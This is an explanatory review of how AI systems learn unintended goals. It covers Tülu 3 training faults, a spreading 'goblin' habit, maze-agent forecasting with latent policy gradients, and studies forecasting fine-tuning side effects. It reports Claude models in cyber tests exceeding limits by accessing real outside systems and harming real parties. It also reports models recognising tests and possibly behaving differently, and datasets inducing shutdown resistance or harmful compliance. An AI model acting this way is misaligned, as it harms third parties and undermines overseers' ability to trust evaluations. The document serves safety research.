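These figures show how easily the program could find faults, but they are weak evidence of how often users encounter them. When the researchers rephrased the worst prompts and sampled many replies, most of the average failure rates were still in the tens of per cent, so the faults did not depend on the exact wording.

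Nobody outside the companies can apply the first two checks to the commercial models, because the training data is private. But the Allen Institute for AI released all of the data for its Tülu 3, so Murray and colleagues could trace several faults to their sources.

In the clearest case, about 250 training examples asked when someone had invented something they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct answer rejected the claim. Rejecting false claims and rejecting all claims of this form gave the same answers on these examples. Tülu 3 then rejected true claims of the same form, denying that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The feedback was correct, and the models still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time, so they had kept the intended skill.

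To test the cause, the researchers varied the number of these examples in training. Removing the false claims, or adding true claims with correct answers, reduced the error. This is the best-documented case in a released model that passes all three checks, though the unintended rule is a modest goal, since it concerns when to contradict someone.

Other faults in Tülu 3 do not qualify as learned unintended goals. One of its mathematics datasets often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the dataset's answers called a software tool that Tülu 3 did not have. Adding LaTeX to other problems made the model call the tool 50% more often, invent its output, and get more answers wrong. This fault does not qualify because the training answers were unsuitable for a model without the tool, so the feedback was at fault, and because the model became less accurate.

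The training data alone is not enough to predict which accidental rules a model will adopt. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three post-training methods on training sets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading pattern. Models often did worse with the higher share, but not always, and no method was best in every case.

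### A habit that spread between product versions

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case from the company's own models in unusual detail. After GPT-5.1 launched, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and later models used creature metaphors even more. Users who chose the "Nerdy" personality received only 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

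The company found that the reward for the Nerdy personality had favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. It had applied that reward only to training conversations with the Nerdy instruction, but creature words also became more common in answers given without the instruction, by nearly the same proportion. The company thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training data then reinforced the habit.

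The case fails the first check, since the reward favoured something that nobody had asked for. How the habit spread is a separate matter. Training under one instruction carried the habit over to conversations without it, whereas in the experiment with Alice and Bob, training under one label made the model refuse under the other. Knowing that a reward applies in only one context is therefore not enough to predict what the model will do in other contexts.

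### Incidents that outsiders cannot yet classify

More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability in 2026. In one, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

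Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in the released products.

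The third check is easy here because the models were clearly skilled, but the other two are difficult. "Complete the task" and "complete the task within its limits" may have led to the same actions in training, if training took place in closed simulations where exceeding the limits was rare or harmless. Or the feedback may have rewarded overstepping, which would be misspecification. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened.

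Another possible explanation for the four incidents with the configuration error is that a model had a false belief that it was in a simulation, rather than a wrong goal. This explanation is weaker for the Institute's test, where internet access was part of the design.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault sounds like a proxy goal, but a description of the models' behaviour cannot show how training produced it. In its September 2026 system card, a document on the safety and abilities of new models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

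Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also recognises the difficulty that the fish recipes illustrate. It judges the expected harm from severe context-dependent misbehaviour to be low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Tests are one such context. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now tell tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. A model that has learned to behave well and one that has learned to behave well only during tests would produce the same results in every test they recognise, so good results cannot distinguish the two. The difference would appear only in real use, or in tests that the model mistakes for real use.

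*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, draws on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal measurements suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema argues that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Until a developer publishes that estimate, outsiders cannot tell whether a clean audit result would hold when the model no longer thinks it is being tested.

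## Whether toy experiments can forecast which goal an agent learns

People discovered most of the wrong goals described so far only after training, when they tested the system in a new situation. Developers would rather know beforehand. If toy experiments are informative about goals, researchers should be able to use them to predict an agent's goal from a description of its training. Brown and Young ran the most thorough test of this idea so far.

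### Mazes with coloured objects

Their agents see a picture of a maze and move one cell at a time. An agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each move that doesn't reach it. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. The goal is black, red or blue, and its shape is a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gives 12 possible goals. Within one stage of training, the goal stays the same while the maze changes every episode.

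If the goal during training is always a red cross, "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to any object" all earn full reward. Training then covers only one cell of the diagonal grid. Whether the agent will later prefer a black cross or a red diamond depends on its inductive bias.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then copied each agent and trained each copy on one of eight second goals, the four shapes in red or black. They left out blue because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so results for blue should be much the same as for red. This produced 108 agents. Another 190 agents were trained with distractors, which are objects that gave no reward.

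The test used 24 objects, one for each combination of four colours and six shapes. Green, the circle and the hollow diamond had never been features of a goal. Each possible pair of objects formed one test environment, for 276 in total. Each of the 298 agents played 100 episodes in each environment, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

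### Consistent preferences that outlast their reward

Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences among objects it had never seen together. Brown and Young tested for consistency by scoring the objects for each agent the way chess federations rate players. In this system, odds multiply, so an agent that picks a blue ring over a black plus at odds of 2 to 1, and the plus over a green circle at 3 to 1, should pick the ring over the circle at 6 to 1. Only 24 scores must account for 276 comparisons, so they can fit well only if the preferences are consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

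The agents therefore behaved in new mazes roughly as if each object had a fixed value, so it is reasonable to describe what they learned as a goal. On average, though, the objects scored lower than the option of reaching neither. It is unclear whether an agent that let the time run out was ignoring both objects or had lost some of its skill.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but there were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and valued diamonds only a little.

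Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably.

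### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's forecasting method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change those ten numbers.

An object is a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross. The value of an object to the agent is

v = φ · S w.

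S is the saliency matrix, a ten-by-ten table that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of another.

The preference function turns values into behaviour. If the maze contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

With two objects, *a* and *b*, the chances of reaching *a*, reaching *b* and reaching neither are in the ratio e^vₐ : e^v_b : 1.

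Simulated training then changes *w* in whichever direction most quickly increases

J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second favours some randomness, and its weight τ stands for how imperfectly the agents pursue their goals. The direction of steepest increase is

(1 − τv) p (1 − p) Sᵀφ.

Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so *w* moves in a straight line. It stops when v reaches 1/τ, because the first factor is then zero.

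All the settings of *w* that give the goal the value 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. The direction Sᵀφ is perpendicular to it, so training ends at the point on the hyperplane nearest to where it began. Mathematicians call this a projection, and the result is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ.

A second stage starts from the *w* that the first stage produced and projects it onto the second goal's hyperplane. Because a projection changes *w* as little as possible, *w* retains much of the first goal. The formula is exact only if training runs to completion, but the simulation takes 100 steps per stage. If a distractor is present, each step also lowers the value of the distractor's features.

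### A red cross, then a red diamond

Suppose every shape has saliency 2, every colour has saliency 1, features don't affect one another, and *w* starts at zero. Let V be the target value 1/τ. For a red cross, Sᵀφ has a 1 for red and a 2 for cross, so its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. Training therefore sets the entry of *w* for red to V/5 and the entry for cross to 2V/5.

Each feature's value is its weight times its saliency, so red is worth 1 × V/5 = 0.2V and the cross shape is worth 2 × 2V/5 = 0.8V. A black cross thus has 0.8 of the goal's value and a red diamond has 0.2. Saliency affects both how much training changes *w* and the value calculated from *w*, so a 2-to-1 difference in saliency becomes 4 to 1 in value. If V is 2, the probabilities that the agent goes to the black cross, the red diamond or neither are in the ratio e^1.6 : e^0.4 : 1, which gives 67%, 20% and 13%.

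This calculation resembles the one Lippl and Stachenfeld used for networks that name shapes and colours, which also divides credit for an answer in proportion to salience. The same arithmetic can describe a network misnaming a shape and an agent pursuing the wrong goal, which gives some support to the view that the two failures share a cause.

Suppose the agent trains on a red diamond next. The red diamond already has a value of 0.2V, so it needs another 0.8V. Training splits that amount 1 to 4 as before, adding 0.16V for red and 0.64V for diamond.

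| Share of V | Red cross only | Red cross, then red diamond | Red diamond only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| **Cross** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Diamond** | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

Red gains value from appearing in both goals, and diamond ends up with a lower value than it would have had without the first stage, as in the real agents. The old goal, a red cross, is now worth 1.16V and the new one, a red diamond, is worth V, so this simulated agent would still usually choose the cross in a maze that contained both.

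Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. An animal that has already learned that a sound signals food learns little about a light that later accompanies the sound. Brown and Young drew partly on the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of animal learning that accounts for blocking.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The researchers fitted the saliencies by adjusting S, τ and a starting value for *w* until the simulated choices matched the real ones as closely as possible. These 57 numbers are shared by all 298 agents. The fitted strengths of the features that appeared in goals are below, on a scale where the worked example's shapes would score 4 and its colours 1.

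| Cross | Ring | Plus | Blue | Red | Diamond | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Red and blue are nearly equal in strength, as expected from their similar places in the image, and both are stronger than diamond. If the starting value is ignored, shape accounts for about 67% of a red cross's value in the fitted matrix but only about 44% of a red diamond's. This matches the exception among the real agents. The finding that shape outweighs colour is therefore an average over particular shapes and colours.

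Brown and Young measured accuracy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies of the three outcomes match the observed ones and grows as they diverge. In the harder test, they fitted the 57 numbers only to agents with one stage of training, then predicted the choices of agents with two.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
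|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model fitted to one-stage agents had about half the error of the equal-chances guess, although it had no data on agents that had changed goals. Ignoring the first stage made the forecast much worse, so an agent's latest training alone predicts its goals poorly. Ignoring only the order of the stages worsened the forecast less. Order does matter, but it explains little of the overall variation, and Brown and Young think their model may not yet capture its effects fully.

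When fitted to all agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut cases. The figure was 79.0% when the calculation left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Part of the model's success therefore comes from predicting how often agents reach either object.

If a model treats each agent's value for an object as the sum of its values for the object's features, its error on the full data can't fall below 0.125, even with a separate fit for every agent. The method achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement this limit allows over predicting equal chances. Giving every object its own score would lower the error to 0.092, so agents respond to some combinations of features in ways that a sum can't express.

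These forecasts cover new training histories made from familiar parts. To obtain the saliencies, Brown and Young had to train agents in the same maze with the same objects, and they could not have used the method to predict, before that training, that crosses matter more than diamonds. They also used one network design, one learning algorithm, one kind of task and at most two stages. The assumption that values add up suits objects made of a colour and a shape, but Brown and Young caution that it may fail for goals that don't break down this way.

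Each agent also trained with only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many related training histories partly make up for this, which is reasonable for averages but less so for a single agent. In the earlier maze study, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. One highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, which no other capable agent did. Another did worse than random movement on certain colours of line. A forecast based only on training history would have missed both behaviours.

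### Why classifiers rank the features differently

The ranking of shape over colour reversed in classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues trained on coloured dSprites images, so applying it to another system would require further experiments.

The researchers confounded four cues: colour, shape, scale and orientation. They trained a plain feed-forward network, a small convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer. All three sorted new combinations by colour almost 100% of the time. ResNet20 also relied slightly on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little over ten runs with different starting parameters. When colour was not among the cues, the networks relied mainly on scale.

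Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by how complex each cue is. They trained versions of ResNet20 of different sizes to memorise the labels for one cue at a time, and recorded the smallest that could do it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation was beyond the largest network they tried, which had 273,000. According to a theory they draw on, the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce a rule f falls quickly as its complexity K(f) grows:

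p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. Simple rules thus take up far more of the space of possible parameters, so training is more likely to end at one.

To test this, they took networks that already followed shape, scale or orientation, shifted their parameters by a random amount and trained them again on the confounded images. The further they shifted a network, the more it tended to end up following colour. Networks that already followed colour kept following it even after large shifts.

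The images are a more likely reason for the disagreement than the use of convolutional networks, which both studies included. In the maze, every cross is the same small pattern in a cell of 16 by 16 pixels, while a dSprites heart can appear at six sizes and forty angles. In dSprites, colour marks the only object on a black background, while a black goal in the maze looks like a wall. The tasks also differ, because a maze agent has to find one object and a classifier has to tell several apart. Shape may be an easier cue in the maze, in which case the complexity explanation could be right for both studies even though the rankings differ. Measuring how large a network each maze feature needs would test this.

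The maze results are also inconsistent. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line seemed to prefer colour, but that preference largely depended on which colour channel an agent had come to use. A developer therefore can't tell from these studies whether a new robot will follow colour or shape. The procedure could still carry over if the developer first measured the saliencies in that robot.

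Such a forecast requires knowing which features to measure. Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity were confounded. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The three cues together did not explain the networks' perfect scores on the confounded images, so the networks were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled.

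### Forecasts for language models

Several groups have tried to forecast what language models will learn, although these models have no short list of features like colour and shape. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the task as estimating, before training, whether a dataset will cause unintended behaviour.

The closest counterpart to the maze study is *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, by Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026). They trained three language models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how 23 other traits shifted. They compared several ways of predicting the shifts caused by supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship.

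| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the observed shifts |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| Asking for the trait in the model's instructions | 0.58 |
| Average shift after training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's prediction | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

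The best forecasts came from running the experiment on something similar, as in the mazes. Forecasts made by reasoning about the data were much worse, even when a strong model did the reasoning. Some shifts were hard to anticipate, such as when fine-tuning for cooperation also made all three models comply more with harmful requests.

The last row bears on latent policy gradients, a method in which the influence between two features is mutual, so if training on crosses lowers the value of rings, training on rings lowers the value of crosses. This kind of symmetry predicted the shifts poorly for supervised fine-tuning, but fairly well (0.56) when Hunter and colleagues used reinforcement learning, as Brown and Young did. They also found that fine-tuning one of the models on almost any trait tended to move it back towards its pretrained-only version. This may be another case of early training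 persisting beneath later training, though Hunter and colleagues trained each combination only once.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would make a given model more prone to a fault such as deception or flattery. They scored forecasters by how often they rated a case where the fault appeared above one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that simply read the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system that combined four measurements scored 0.80:

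- how often the fault had appeared in earlier experiments,
- how prone the model was to it before fine-tuning,
- how consistently the data pushed towards that fault,
- how strongly the data pushed towards any fault.

Like latent policy gradients, this system fits a few interpretable numbers to past training runs. Chen and colleagues fitted them on weaker models and tested them on stronger ones with unseen datasets, which is a larger step than going from one-stage to two-stage agents in the same maze. However, the labels came from multiple-choice questions, and the training was all supervised, on sets of 1,000 examples. The researchers also used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from ordinary conversation data. The resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed no clear advantage in a test with open-ended conversations.

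Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied harder cases in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but each cause one of eight unrelated behaviours. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions and answers responded to criticism with repeated apologies. In 63% of attempts, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets named a behaviour that the data caused, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model did so in 86% of attempts, though much of that came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which most of the sampled datasets also caused. In 57% of attempts, the model named the behaviour the dataset was built to cause, compared with 21% for the researchers. These figures are weak evidence about typical training data, because the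 search selected datasets whose effects were hard to guess.

Ye and colleagues used one small model to search for datasets, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried. This fits the finding by Hunter and colleagues that similar fine-tuning shifts different models in similar ways, and it suggests that a trial on a small model is a useful forecast of the effect on other models. The effects of the most surprising datasets carried over less often (53%), and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training.

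How a model generalises from fine-tuning also depends on its state beforehand. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on the same insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes a similar result for a skill. Ten language models that differed only in their pretraining seed went through the same fine-tuning, and their scores on questions that required combining two facts ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. The maze agents also differed only in seed and generalised differently.

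All of these forecasts concern behaviour that a test can score. Forecasts of the motives behind the behaviour are still theoretical. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, starts from the idea that reinforcement learning favours motives that lead to high-reward behaviour. Many motives meet that condition, including wanting reward itself and pursuing an unrelated long-term aim. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, still describes the model as useful, but says that it leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives.

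AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* sets out similar possibilities for an imagined future system, including that it ends up wanting to score highly on its training metric or that it pursues proxy goals. Like "sort by colour" and "sort by shape", these goals could fit the same training data. The maze study could do more than list the possible rules because it had measured how strongly each feature drives learning, and the essays have no such measurements for motives.
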